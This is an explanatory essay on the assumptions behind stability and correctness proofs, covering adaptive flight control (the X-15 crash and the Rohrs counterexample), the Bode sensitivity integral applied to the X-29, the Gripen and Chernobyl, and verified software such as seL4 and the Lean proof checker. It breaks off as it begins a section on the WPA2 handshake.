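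Adams came out of the spin about half a minute later, upside down and diving at more than four times the speed of sound. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle. It drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate of 26° per second, and he could not pull out of the dive. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54, and Adams died. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe this as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

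In January 1968, the accident investigation board speculated that Adams was susceptible to spatial disorientation. Barshi and colleagues, drawing on NASA's later review, found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experiments. They do identify several errors. Adams did not correct the drift when he took direct control of the rockets with his left hand. He appears to have read an instrument as if it were in the other of its two display modes, and NASA notes that the instrument did not indicate which mode was active. He also forgot to switch off the MH-96 when he took direct control, and switching it off would probably have prevented the limit cycle. Barshi and colleagues stress that his workload was extremely high by then.

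Ground controllers had better information than Adams did. Their telemetry became erratic a minute after launch, and its altitude and speed figures did not match the radar's. The controllers did not tell him this, and half a minute before the spin they told him that he was in "real good shape". Barshi and colleagues conclude that the aircraft could very likely have recovered if the controllers had ended the mission when the malfunctions appeared. They also list the MH-96's tendency to enter limit cycles at high gain as a known problem.

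### The 2008 reconstruction

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008) simulated the flight with a model of the aircraft and a reconstruction of the MH-96. They modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted to a heading error of about 15°, held it for a while near the top of its climb, then fell into a spinning dive. The adaptive gain went into a limit cycle, as it had in 1967.

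Unlike the real X-15, the simulated aircraft did not rock its wings excessively and never recovered from its spin. Dydek and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to techniques that Adams used and their controller lacked. They also warn that the model probably becomes inaccurate soon after the dive begins.

The reconstruction therefore identifies one fault that could have produced much of the sequence, but it doesn't establish that the tail surface lost 80 per cent of its effect. NASA's review attributes the same sequence to electrical noise, unreliable instruments, the pilot's errors and the controllers' silence. In that account, the MH-96 becomes decisive only in the last 17 seconds.

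Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof, and the simulated aircraft survived the same fault and completed the flight. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller, which is much more than one simulation can support. They had designed the new controller for lost effectiveness and saturated actuators, so they tested it on a kind of fault it was meant to handle. Their description of the simulated aircraft also includes no structural vibration. On the real X-15, even the conventional low-gain system had made the tail surfaces resonate, and NASA had to add a deep filter to the MH-96 to avoid this. The filter added lag, which caused limit cycles until engineers lowered the range of gains.

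Engineers could have found the danger without a proof. NASA reports that analysts later explained the limit cycle with describing functions, a pencil-and-paper method, already available in the 1960s, for predicting oscillations in nonlinear systems.

### What the proofs of the late 1970s assumed

The proofs mostly concerned model reference adaptive control, in which the designer specifies a reference model that responds to commands in the desired way. A small example shows how the proof works. Take the plant

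dy/dt = −y + 2u

and suppose that the designer wants its output y to follow the output y_M of the reference model

dy_M/dt = −3y_M + 3r

where r is the command. The controller is u = k_r r + k_y y. A designer who knew the plant would choose k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1, which makes the two equations identical. The adaptive controller starts with other values and changes them according to the error e = y − y_M:

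dk_r/dt = −re and dk_y/dt = −ye

Let a and b be the differences between the two gains and their ideal values. The error then obeys de/dt = −3e + 2(ar + by). Now consider the quantity

V = e²/2 + a² + b²

When we differentiate V, the terms containing a and b cancel, leaving dV/dt = −3e². V therefore never increases, so the error and the gains stay bounded. A short further argument shows that the error tends to zero for any bounded command. The design doesn't require the values of the plant coefficients a and b, only that b is positive.

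The cancellation works because a wrong gain immediately affects the rate of change of the output. In general, the designer must know the plant's relative degree, which is the number of times one must differentiate the output before the command appears. The relative degree also determines the lag at very high frequencies, which is 90° per unit of relative degree in a stable plant like this one. This plant has relative degree one, so its lag never reaches 180° and the adaptive loop can raise its gain without limit.

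Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, point out that all these proofs assumed the plant's relative degree is known. For digital controllers, this meant assuming that the plant's delay is a known, whole number of sampling periods. But every physical system has unmodelled dynamics at high enough frequencies, which can add lag and change the relative degree. The small-gain condition requires only a bound on the size of these dynamics, but the adaptive proofs required knowledge of their phase, which models describe least accurately.

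### The Rohrs counterexample

Rohrs and colleagues tested the assumption on the plant above, with a second factor that the designer had neglected:

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The added part has two poles at −15 ± 2j. Its motions die away about 15 times faster than those of the modelled plant and barely oscillate, so an engineer would normally leave it out. But it raises the relative degree from one to three, and the total phase lag passes 180° at 16.1 radians per second. With fixed gains this would hardly matter, because the loop is stable for any k_y between −17.03 and 0.5, and the ideal value for the modelled plant is −1.

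The adaptive controller started from k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, which are also safe. The simulations ended as follows.

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 s |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability in 20 s |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within 72 s |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Slow drift, then unstable within 560 s |
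| 0 | Constant, 3.0 | Slow drift, then unstable within 1,120 s |

The first command fails because of how the controller adapts. The controller multiplies the error by the command or the output, integrates the product, and multiplies the result by the same signal. If the error and that signal both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product has a constant part, and the integral of a constant grows without limit. The controller therefore amplifies that sine wave more and more. The amplified signal still opposes the error at 8 radians per second, but at 16.1 it arrives half a cycle late and adds to the error.

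In this simulation, the instability began while the gains were still well inside the range that is safe for a fixed controller, so checking their current values would not have revealed anything wrong. Designers can avoid the problem by keeping such frequencies out of the command, but they cannot keep them out of disturbances.

### Drift behind a steady output

In the fourth simulation, the disturbance is 0.5 sin 8t, a frequency the loop can handle. The output seems to settle into a small, steady oscillation that an operator could easily accept, but k_y drifts away from zero until the loop becomes unstable. With a constant command, Rohrs and colleagues found no frequency at which a sinusoidal disturbance avoided causing drift.

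The last simulation in the table makes the cause easy to see. The command is zero, so the reference model's output is zero too, and the error is simply the measured output y. The rule for the gain becomes

dk_y/dt = −y²

A square is never negative, so k_y can only decrease. It stops decreasing only if the measured output is exactly zero, and a constant disturbance d prevents that.

We can also estimate how long the loop lasts. Write K for −k_y. The feedback reduces the disturbance to d/(1 + 2K) at the measured output, so

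dK/dt = d²/(1 + 2K)²

Integrating from the starting value of 0.65 to the limit of 17.03 gives a time of about 7,200/d² seconds. With d = 3, the loop lasts about 13 minutes. It lasts about 22 hours if the disturbance is a tenth as large, and about three months if it is a hundredth as large. Rohrs and colleagues state more generally that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of whatever part of the disturbance remains at the output. Filtering out most of a disturbance therefore delays the failure but does not prevent it.

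The measured output also improves during the drift. For d = 3, it falls from 1.3 at the start to less than 0.1 just before the loop goes unstable, because a higher gain suppresses the disturbance more strongly. A controller that fails within a day would therefore pass an hour-long test, and an engineer who watched only the tracking error would see it improve until shortly before the failure. Plotting k_y would reveal the problem much earlier, but only to someone who knew roughly where the stability limit lies, which depends on the dynamics missing from the model.

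When the dynamics are less well damped, the gain can drift less before the loop fails. Rohrs and colleagues repeated the 8 radians per second test with such a plant and a disturbance of only 0.1. The gain drifted more slowly but didn't have to drift as far, so the loop failed after about the same time.

### Replies from Åström and others

The result caused a long argument in the field, partly because of how strongly it was worded in the first versions. In an earlier paper with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) wrote that a physical system under these algorithms "will eventually become unstable". In the 1985 version, they limited the conclusion to the algorithms as published and acknowledged that sufficiently varied commands might overcome some of the problems.

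In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström explained why variety in the command helps. If the command is constant, many pairs of gains fit the data equally well. In the example, every pair with k_r + k_y = 0.5 brings the output exactly to a constant command, including the safe pair (1.5, −1) and the pair (16.5, −16), which is close to the limit. A disturbance can therefore push the gains along this line. A sinusoidal command prevents this because only one pair gives the right response to it.

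Åström accepted that a designer may not be able to choose the command. In that case, he proposed, the controller can monitor whether its signals carry enough information to learn from. If they do not, it can add small test signals or stop adapting until conditions improve. He wrote that several practical systems already did this, and summarized the rule as "don't fit a model to bad data". His proposal checks an assumption of the proof at runtime, and it monitors the right quantity, since the tracking error is a poor indicator of whether that assumption holds.

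Rohrs and colleagues were less confident about test signals. The usual measure of a signal's variety also counts the frequencies that destabilise the loop, so the test signals must be concentrated at low frequencies and strong enough to outweigh the disturbance. Even then, the loop may tolerate only an extremely small modelling error. They recommended using the existing algorithms only where the system could switch to "known stable backup controllers" or had some other safeguard. This kind of fallback is a simpler mode that takes over when something goes wrong. Someone still has to decide when to switch, and in the drift simulations the output gives little warning.

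### Robust adaptive control

Other researchers changed the learning rule so that the gains could not drift indefinitely. Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, describe three of these changes. Projection confines each gain to a range chosen in advance. The σ-modification adds a leak that constantly pulls the gains towards zero:

dk_y/dt = −ye − σk_y

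The e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so that it fades as the error does.

In the example, with zero command, d = 3 and σ = 0.1, the upward push on K balances the leak at K = 2.5, far below the limit of 17.03. By the same calculation, the gain stays below the limit for any constant disturbance smaller than about 45. Without the leak, even the smallest constant disturbance eventually destabilised the loop. But the leak pulls the gains away from their ideal values even when the original assumptions hold, so the tracking error no longer tends to zero. Xargay and colleagues add that these modifications did not always prevent drift predictably, and that designers still could not tell from them how the system would behave while it was learning.

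Proofs for the modified rules came slowly. *Robust Adaptive Control w/ applications in flight control* (Hussain, 2019) explains that classical gain and phase margins are not defined while a controller is adapting, because the loop is nonlinear. Earlier proofs covered only narrow classes of unmodelled dynamics or restricted the starting state. Hussain and several colleagues used projection with computed limits on the gains to prove that all signals stay bounded from any starting state, for all unmodelled dynamics that meet a stated frequency condition. This gives adaptive control an explicit uncertainty class. The result applies to linear plants on which sensors measure every state, as the margins of the linear-quadratic regulator also require.

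L1 adaptive control estimates the effect of all the unknowns very quickly, but passes its correction through a low-pass filter before it reaches the plant, so that fast learning cannot send fast commands into unmodelled dynamics. The stability proof relies on a condition similar to the small-gain condition rather than on exact knowledge of the relative degree. This condition requires a bound on how strongly the unknown disturbance can vary with the output.

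Xargay and colleagues, who include developers of L1 control and Lena Valavani from the original Rohrs paper, tested a version of the Rohrs example on a small unmanned aircraft with a commercial autopilot. In software, they inserted a slow, lightly damped oscillating system between the aircraft's measured turn rate and the adaptive controller, which made the test harsher than the original example with its fast, well-damped poles. They first ran a conventional adaptive controller in a simulation that included the real flight hardware. The controller tracked slow commands well, but when the command oscillated at 1 radian per second, it produced bursts of turn-rate commands of up to 100° per second. Only limits inside the autopilot kept the simulated aircraft under control. The e-modification stopped these bursts after tuning.

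The L1 controller remained stable in simulation and in flight with the added dynamics. For commands faster than about 0.6 radians per second, the filter starts to block the correction, so tracking worsens. The flights support the theory for dynamics that the researchers chose and injected themselves, which are easier to handle than unknown ones.

NASA made a more conservative choice for its Space Launch System rocket. Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues describe an adaptive component that multiplies the gain of a conventional controller to help in extreme conditions. According to NASA, it makes the controller more responsive when the rocket strays too far from its commanded path, and less responsive when it detects undesirable oscillations. NASA studied the 1967 accident while it was flight-testing the component. In those tests, an F/A-18 fighter imitated the rocket over more than 100 trajectories.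 The adaptive part is directly tied to classical stability margins, and engineers can check the conventional controller's margins before launch.

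## Unstable machines with thin margins: the X-29, the Gripen and Chernobyl

Doyle's remark that some unstable plants allow only a small margin under any controller follows from a theorem about feedback. An unstable plant, such as a broomstick balanced on a palm, moves away from its target faster and faster unless something corrects it. The faster it diverges relative to its controller's speed, the smaller the best achievable margin. Engineers can use the theorem to estimate that margin before designing anything.

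### The Bode sensitivity integral

The theorem concerns the sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L), which designers also limit in H-infinity design. Feedback reduces a disturbance at frequencies where |S| is below 1 and enlarges it where |S| is above 1. A high |S| also means a small margin, because the distance from L to the dangerous point −1 is 1/|S|. For every stable loop whose gain falls off fast enough at high frequencies,

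∫₀^∞ ln |S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles of L)

Without control, the motion associated with an unstable pole p grows as eᵖᵗ. If L has no unstable poles, the total is zero, so reducing the sensitivity at some frequencies increases it by the same amount, on a logarithmic scale, at others. If the plant is unstable, the increases must exceed the reductions.

No controller can lower this total. The plant's gain is infinite at s = p, so S is zero there under every controller that stabilises the loop. By a theorem of complex analysis, that zero fixes the total over all frequencies. A controller with unstable poles of its own raises the total.

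The control engineer Gunter Stein built his 1989 lecture, *Respect the Unstable*, around this result. In the printed version, Stein (2003) compares ln |S| to dirt and the designer to a ditch digger, who can move the dirt but not get rid of it.

Stein points out that the designer could spread the dirt very thinly over an infinite range of frequencies only if the loop followed its design precisely at very high frequencies, where no real machine is predictable. He defines the available bandwidth, Ωₐ, as the frequency up to which the real loop stays close to its design. Above Ωₐ, engineers can rely only on the gain falling off, so almost all of the dirt has to fit below it.

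A broomstick of length ℓ, balanced upright with its weight at the top, has an unstable pole at p = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity. If |S| has a constant value M up to the available bandwidth Ωₐ and equals 1 beyond it, the integral gives M = exp(πp/Ωₐ). Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 rad/s. At 12.5 rad/s, M is 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.2 for 30 cm and 12 for 10 cm. With the shortest stick, L passes within 0.08 of −1, so a small error in the person's response can make the stick fall.

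### The X-29 estimate

The X-29 was a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds for efficiency. At subsonic speeds the lift acts further forward, which made the aircraft much more unstable. Its unstable pole reached about 6 rad/s, so a deviation in pitch doubled every 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

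He estimated the available bandwidth at 40 rad/s, citing the bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the flight computer. He then assumed an ideal shape for the sensitivity. It rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁ = 3 rad/s, the limit of good performance, stays at its peak M up to Ωₐ, and equals 1 beyond. For this shape the integral becomes

Ω₁(ln M − 1) + (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln M = πp

and therefore

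M = exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ) = exp((18.85 + 3)/40) ≈ 1.7

A peak of M guarantees a phase margin of at least 2 arcsin(1/(2M)), which is 34° here. US military specifications required 45°. Guaranteeing 45° requires a peak of at most 1.31. With the same pole, that would take an available bandwidth of about 82 rad/s, twice Stein's estimate for the aircraft.

The phase margin can exceed this bound, because L may come closest to −1 in a direction other than pure lag. But when Stein turned the ideal shape into a loop engineers could build, its phase margin was only 35°.

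Stein recalls that design teams at several companies used automated design methods and argued for years about why none of their controllers met the specification. They could have learned from the integral at the start that the requirement was barely achievable. The X-29 eventually flew under a relaxed specification, with less tolerance for modelling error than originally required. Engineers measured its stability margins in flight, so they knew how much error it could tolerate. It completed 374 flights without an accident.

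### NASA's re-examination

In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (2025), the NASA engineer Jared Grauer checked Stein's analysis against detailed models of the X-29. The theorem held. For one model, numerical integration gave 9.5872, which is π times the unstable pole. A bandwidth of 40 rad/s was also about right for that model, but not for the reasons Stein gave. The fuselage began to bend at about 70 rad/s rather than 40, and the computer was fast enough not to impose the limit.

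Grauer traced the limit to an actuator with a pole at 20 rad/s and to the control law. The loop's available bandwidth was only about 16 rad/s with the sensors and filters included. A compensator that offset some of the lag raised it to about 40 rad/s. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein had described it as a constraint that the hardware imposes in advance.

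The result depends heavily on the chosen bandwidth. The table uses Stein's formula with p = 6 and Ω₁ = 3 rad/s.

| Available bandwidth | Source of the figure | Peak sensitivity | Guaranteed phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rad/s | Slowest part of the actuator | 3.0 | 19° |
| 40 rad/s | Stein's estimate | 1.7 | 34° |
| 70 rad/s | Lowest bending frequency in NASA's documents | 1.4 | 43° |

With correct figures for the fuselage and the computer, Stein's reasoning would have given a shortfall of only 2°. Grauer thinks it would have been sensible to use the actuator's pole early in the project, but an engineer who did so would have been too pessimistic.

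Grauer then tried the method on the X-59, an aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin are developing to make a quieter sonic boom. It is about half as unstable as the X-29, with a pole of up to 3.1 rad/s, but its structure also starts to bend at about half the frequency. An estimate from the hardware alone was too optimistic compared with models of 203 flight conditions. Fitting Stein's ideal shape to an individual sensitivity curve did not work well either, since two versions of the fit gave available bandwidths of 16 and 31 rad/s for the same flight condition.

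Engineers had already set lower robustness requirements for the X-59 than for military aircraft in general. When Grauer calculated the gain and phase margins directly from the models, they were acceptable. He concludes that Stein's analysis gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits. The integral is exact, but the accuracy of an estimate based on it depends on the assumed bandwidth.

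### How actuator limits shrink the region of stability

All these margins also assume that the actuators can carry out the controller's commands. Suppose a deviation x grows as dx/dt = px + u, where u is the effect of the actuator. If u cannot exceed U, any deviation larger than U/p keeps growing whatever the controller does.

A limit on the actuator's speed has a similar effect. If u starts at zero and can change no faster than R, the best response to a deviation x₀ is u = −Rt, which gives

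x(t) = (x₀ − R/p²)eᵖᵗ + (R/p²)(1 + pt)

The exponential term dominates unless x₀ is smaller than R/p². Doubling the instability therefore cuts the largest recoverable deviation to a quarter. Stein calls such a system "locally stable", meaning it recovers from small deviations but not large ones.

Rate limits also add lag. An actuator can follow an oscillation of amplitude A and frequency ω only if Aω is at most its maximum speed, so larger commands reduce the available bandwidth. With a maximum speed of 50° per second, it can follow an amplitude of 5° up to 10 rad/s, but an amplitude of 10° only up to 5 rad/s. In Stein's simulation of an X-29 controller, small commands produced a large overshoot that died away. Once the actuator reached its maximum speed, a very slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge. Tests that use only small commands do not reveal this boundary.

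### The two Gripen crashes

Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen fighter was also unstable at subsonic speeds, about half as unstable as the X-29 by Stein's account. According to Aeroseum's *The Gripen*, the first prototype flew on 9 December 1988 and crashed on 2 February 1989 while landing on its sixth flight. The pilot survived.

Aerogrammet's *Okontrollerbar tippsvängning orsakade JAS-haveriet* (1989), an industry staff bulletin, reports the accident board's finding that the pilot had moved the stick more in pitch than the designers had assumed when they sized the control system. This exceeded the stability margins at the critical frequency. The manufacturers added that their control laws had delayed the pilot's commands so much that he fell out of step with the aircraft. Stein's 2003 notes attribute the crash to oscillations involving saturated actuators.

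A parliamentary commission later found that the Swedish procurement agency had reported growing concern about the control system before the crash, as FV-nytt's *JAS-kommissionens rapport om Gripen-projektet* (1994) recounts. But the agency still expected the aircraft to meet its specification, and the government did not pass the concern on clearly to parliament.

Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed on 8 August 1993 during a display over central Stockholm, with the same pilot flying. He ejected unhurt, and about 15 people on the ground reported injuries. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), from Sweden's accident investigation authority, Statens haverikommission, describes the sequence. As the pilot rolled out of a slow turn, he briefly moved the stick fully to the right and then corrected. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed and fell behind his commands,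 so his further corrections were mistimed and made the oscillation larger. The automatic stabilisation used the same surfaces, and his commands took up the movement it needed. The aircraft was uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after he began to leave the turn.

The Gripen had a light to warn that the control surfaces had reached their maximum speed, but it came on only after control was gone. Engineers had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, without analysing how the delay would affect each warning. The aircraft handled normally right up to the limit, which Statens haverikommission calls a "cliff effect", so the pilot had little other sign of trouble.

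Before the crash, a test engineer had found the weakness in a simulator, where he made the aircraft depart from controlled flight with a few full movements of the stick. A test pilot reproduced this with more difficulty and judged the margin sufficient, and the report on the problem was marked "No action". The decision assumed that no pilot would steer that way. The investigators considered the judgement reasonable, but thought the known effects of saturation called for deeper analysis.

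The simulator was also poor evidence for that assumption. In a comparison of landings, all three test pilots moved the stick less in the simulator than in flight, two of them less than a third as much. The aircraft that crashed was also more than 10 per cent lighter than the test aircraft, and its stick moved further and needed less force.

The pilot had also exceeded the display's 20° limit on the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. But later simulations produced the same loss of control well below 20°, so the flaw, which every Gripen shared, was also present within the limit.

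Both crashes therefore involved a false assumption about how pilots use the stick. French engineers working on the Rafale fighter tried to avoid relying on one. They recorded pilots' stick movements and replayed them by computer across the whole range of flight conditions. They changed the software to restrict the command wherever a movement brought the aircraft to a physical limit. This reduces performance somewhat, which the French authorities accepted. Stein reports that a second redesign of the Gripen's control laws succeeded, and that the manufacturer finished delivering 30 aircraft in 1996.

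### Chernobyl

Stein's last example is the reactor at Chernobyl that exploded on 26 April 1986. Water boiled as it flowed through the core. Since water absorbs neutrons better than steam, more steam could strengthen the reaction, which would produce still more steam. Engineers measure this effect with the void coefficient, which is positive if steam strengthens the reaction. At normal power other effects outweighed this effect, but at low power the reactor was unstable.

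In Stein's account, the operators were preparing to test whether a turbine could supply electricity while it slowed down. Power fell to 30 megawatts by mistake, and they raised it to 200 by withdrawing control rods, which absorb neutrons. Only six to eight rods remained in the core, far below the required minimum of 30. They had also disabled some automatic shutdown signals. When they cut the steam to the turbine, the amount of steam in the core grew. The power controller drove in all three of its rod banks at full speed, but the response was too small and too slow.

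Stein estimates the Chernobyl reactor's unstable pole at 1.5 to 2 rad/s, so its power doubled about every 0.4 seconds. This instability is much slower than the X-29's and equivalent to that of a ten-foot stick, which is easy to balance by hand. The reactor was lost because its actuators were far slower than the instability.

The IAEA's official reassessment, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), reports that the void coefficient was positive at the time of the accident, although the design documents described it as negative in steady operation. It also reports that the emergency rods needed 18 seconds to enter the core fully.

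The IAEA also describes a fault that Stein does not mention. Each of these rods had a length of graphite below its absorbing part. When the shutdown system started to lower a fully withdrawn rod, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and at first strengthened the reaction there. This casts doubt on Stein's view that the automatic shutdowns would have saved the plant if the operators had left them on, at least if they had been triggered after most of the rods were out.

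The trigger for the runaway is still disputed. Nuclear Engineering International gives two possible explanations, boiling that spread as the cooling pumps slowed or the effect of the rods after an operator pressed the shutdown button. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test, argued in the same publication that the automatic regulator coped with the slowing pumps and that power did not rise. He had an interest in blaming the design, but the first official account was also biased, as the IAEA relied in 1986 on Soviet experts who blamed the operators.

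The operators also could not easily tell how much control they had left. A computer 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes each time to calculate the reserve in the rods. At low power the operators relied mainly on detectors outside the core, which were all at mid-height, so they could not show how the reaction was distributed between top and bottom.

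## Verified software and cryptography: proofs with listed assumptions

Because a program's text determines what it computes, a programmer can describe its behavior much more exactly than an aircraft designer can ever describe an aircraft's. Proofs about software can therefore cover the real program rather than only a simplified model of it, but they still depend on the machine that runs the program and on the unverified code around it. The best-known projects publish their assumptions, so we can compare them with what later went wrong.

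### What a machine-checked proof establishes

To verify a program, engineers write a specification in a formal language and define what each instruction of the programming language does. They then prove that every possible run of the program satisfies the specification. A proof assistant, which is itself a program, checks each logical step.

A programmer can prove that (a + b)/2 lies between a and b for ordinary whole numbers. But if a program stores numbers as signed 32-bit integers, and a and b are both 2,000,000,000, their sum is too large to store. It typically wraps round to −294,967,296, which makes the computed midpoint −147,483,648. If the proof has to use 32-bit arithmetic, the programmer cannot complete it and so discovers the bug.

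Even then, someone has to trust the processor, the proof assistant, the compiler that turns the source code into machine instructions, and any unverified code that supplies a and b. Someone also has to check that the specification means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about the proof assistant Lean, gives two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake makes a proof impossible, but one that makes a statement too weak is harder to notice because the proof succeeds.

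### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full privileges and keeps other programs apart. Its developers have proved that its C code implements an abstract specification. According to seL4's documentation, they have also proved that the specification ensures integrity (no program writes data without authority), confidentiality (no program reads data without authority) and isolation between properly configured components. The proofs rule out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows. Not every property is available on every type of processor.

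In their original article, *seL4*, the developers assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. They have since shortened the list. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* describes an automatic tool that verifies the output of the compiler and linker on some architectures, so users of those architectures no longer need to trust either program. The first five entries in this table make up the current list on the seL4 website. The sixth applies only to the confidentiality proof.

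| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | The hand-written low-level routines work correctly |
| Boot code | The kernel starts from a correct initial state |
| Machine interface | Low-level functions manage the caches and the address-translation hardware correctly |
| Hardware | The processor works as specified, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it |
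| Direct memory access (DMA) | Devices that write straight to memory do not overwrite anything the kernel protects |
| Side channels | The model of the machine includes every relevant way for information to leak |

The developers review the unverified low-level code by hand, but acknowledge that it may still contain faults. In the seL4 Discourse thread *Which code is verified?*, a contributor explains that every piece of C code in the kernel file has a proof, is covered by an explicit assumption, or never runs. The assumptions are in named files that anyone can read.

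### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers disclosed two processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, which together affected most computers in use. To save time, a modern processor starts executing instructions before determining whether they should run. If they should not have run, it discards the results, but the data it fetched can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. By timing its own memory accesses, a hostile program can infer some of that data, even without permission to read it.

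Neither flaw lets a program write where it should not, and the discarded instructions never change the values the kernel computes. The seL4 proofs of integrity and functional correctness therefore still hold on a vulnerable processor. The confidentiality proof remains valid for the modelled machine, but the model omits timing, so secrets could leak on the real machine.

The side-channel assumption failed. A vulnerable processor could still meet its specification, because processor manuals do not rule out leaks through timing. According to a passage from the developers' list, quoted in a comment on Hacker News, the side-channel assumption does not apply to functional correctness or integrity. Because the developers had linked the assumption to one property, it was immediately clear which guarantee had lost its support. Users of an attacked machine would probably not have noticed, because such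 an attack leaves no trace in ordinary logs.

### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, so its proof depends on more unverified code than a kernel's does. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of three such systems with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and found 16 bugs. Some of these crashed servers, gave clients incorrect results or invalidated the guarantees.

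The bugs were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools and in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system. For example, a proof may assume that each message arrives complete or not at all. If the shim cuts off the end of a long message, the verified code will meet its specification but process the wrong data. A specification can also guarantee too little or too much. MIT's lecture notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, give the example of whether a server carries out each request at most once.

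In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Faria (2017) pointed out a more encouraging result. The researchers had spent over eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none, although an analysis of known bugs in unverified systems had turned up protocol bugs. Jones (2017) replied that this was the wrong comparison, and that one should ask which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. That is a fair objection to claims that verification is a good use of resources, but the location of the bugs is still good evidence that the proofs removed the kind of error they covered, and testers can use it to decide where to look. The MIT notes suggest testing specifications and fuzzing the interfaces, which means feeding them large numbers of unusual inputs.

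The gap is wider when engineers verify only the design. Raft is a protocol that keeps copies of data in agreement. Its core has a formal specification, but Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in production code that implements Raft. Antithesis sells testing, but it credits the formal specification with preventing many more bugs.

### Bugs in the proof checker

Engineers usually worry less about the proof checker than about the shim, because the checker is small and many people use it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that for many years Lean's users found very few serious bugs in its checker. In 2026 AI models became good at finding such bugs.

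On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's checker omitted a check on one unusual kind of definition. Nanoda made that check but omitted a different one, and the false proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, but Kumar had used a week-old version. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

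In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. Two days later de Moura reported several such cases. A researcher at OpenAI had used AI to find more mistakes in Lean's checker, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. A second checker is therefore useful if it is up to date and does not share the first one's bugs. Paulson notes that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle, the proof assistant that seL4's developers use.

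Lean's developers responded by verifying a checker called con-leche, which de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). It comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. The official checker verified this proof, which assumes that a standard set theory is consistent. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still affect con-leche, so the developers also made a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler. Some trust remains necessary, but to be accepted, a false proof would have to exploit unrelated bugs in several programs at once.

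### Security proofs as reductions

Most proofs in cryptography also assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. The proof is a reduction, a method for turning any successful attack on the encryption scheme into a solution to the problem. If nobody can solve the problem in a reasonable time, nobody can break the scheme with the kinds of attack the model covers.

Take learning with errors (LWE), a problem behind much of the encryption that is meant to resist quantum computers. Someone chooses a table A of random numbers, a secret list s and a list e of small errors, and publishes A together with

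b = As + e (mod q)

where "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Without the errors, school algebra recovers s. With them, cryptographers assume that nobody can even tell b from a list of random numbers.

In a simple scheme by the computer scientist Oded Regev, A and b form the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a single bit, 0 or 1. Suppose an attacker guesses the encrypted bit correctly 60 per cent of the time. If the key instead contains a random b, the encrypted message provably contains almost no information about the bit, so the attacker is right only about half the time. Anyone could therefore tell a real b from a random one by running the attacker repeatedly and counting correct guesses, which would solve the problem that was assumed to be hard.

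A reduction can also guarantee less security for a scheme than the difficulty of the underlying problem suggests. Suppose one attack on the scheme gives only a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of solving the problem, so one solution requires about 2⁴⁰ attacks. If solving the problem takes 2¹²⁸ operations, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least about 2⁸⁸ operations.

### WPA2: a step missing from the model

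The WPA2 standard protects Wi-Fi connections. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and several colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side verify the other's identity.

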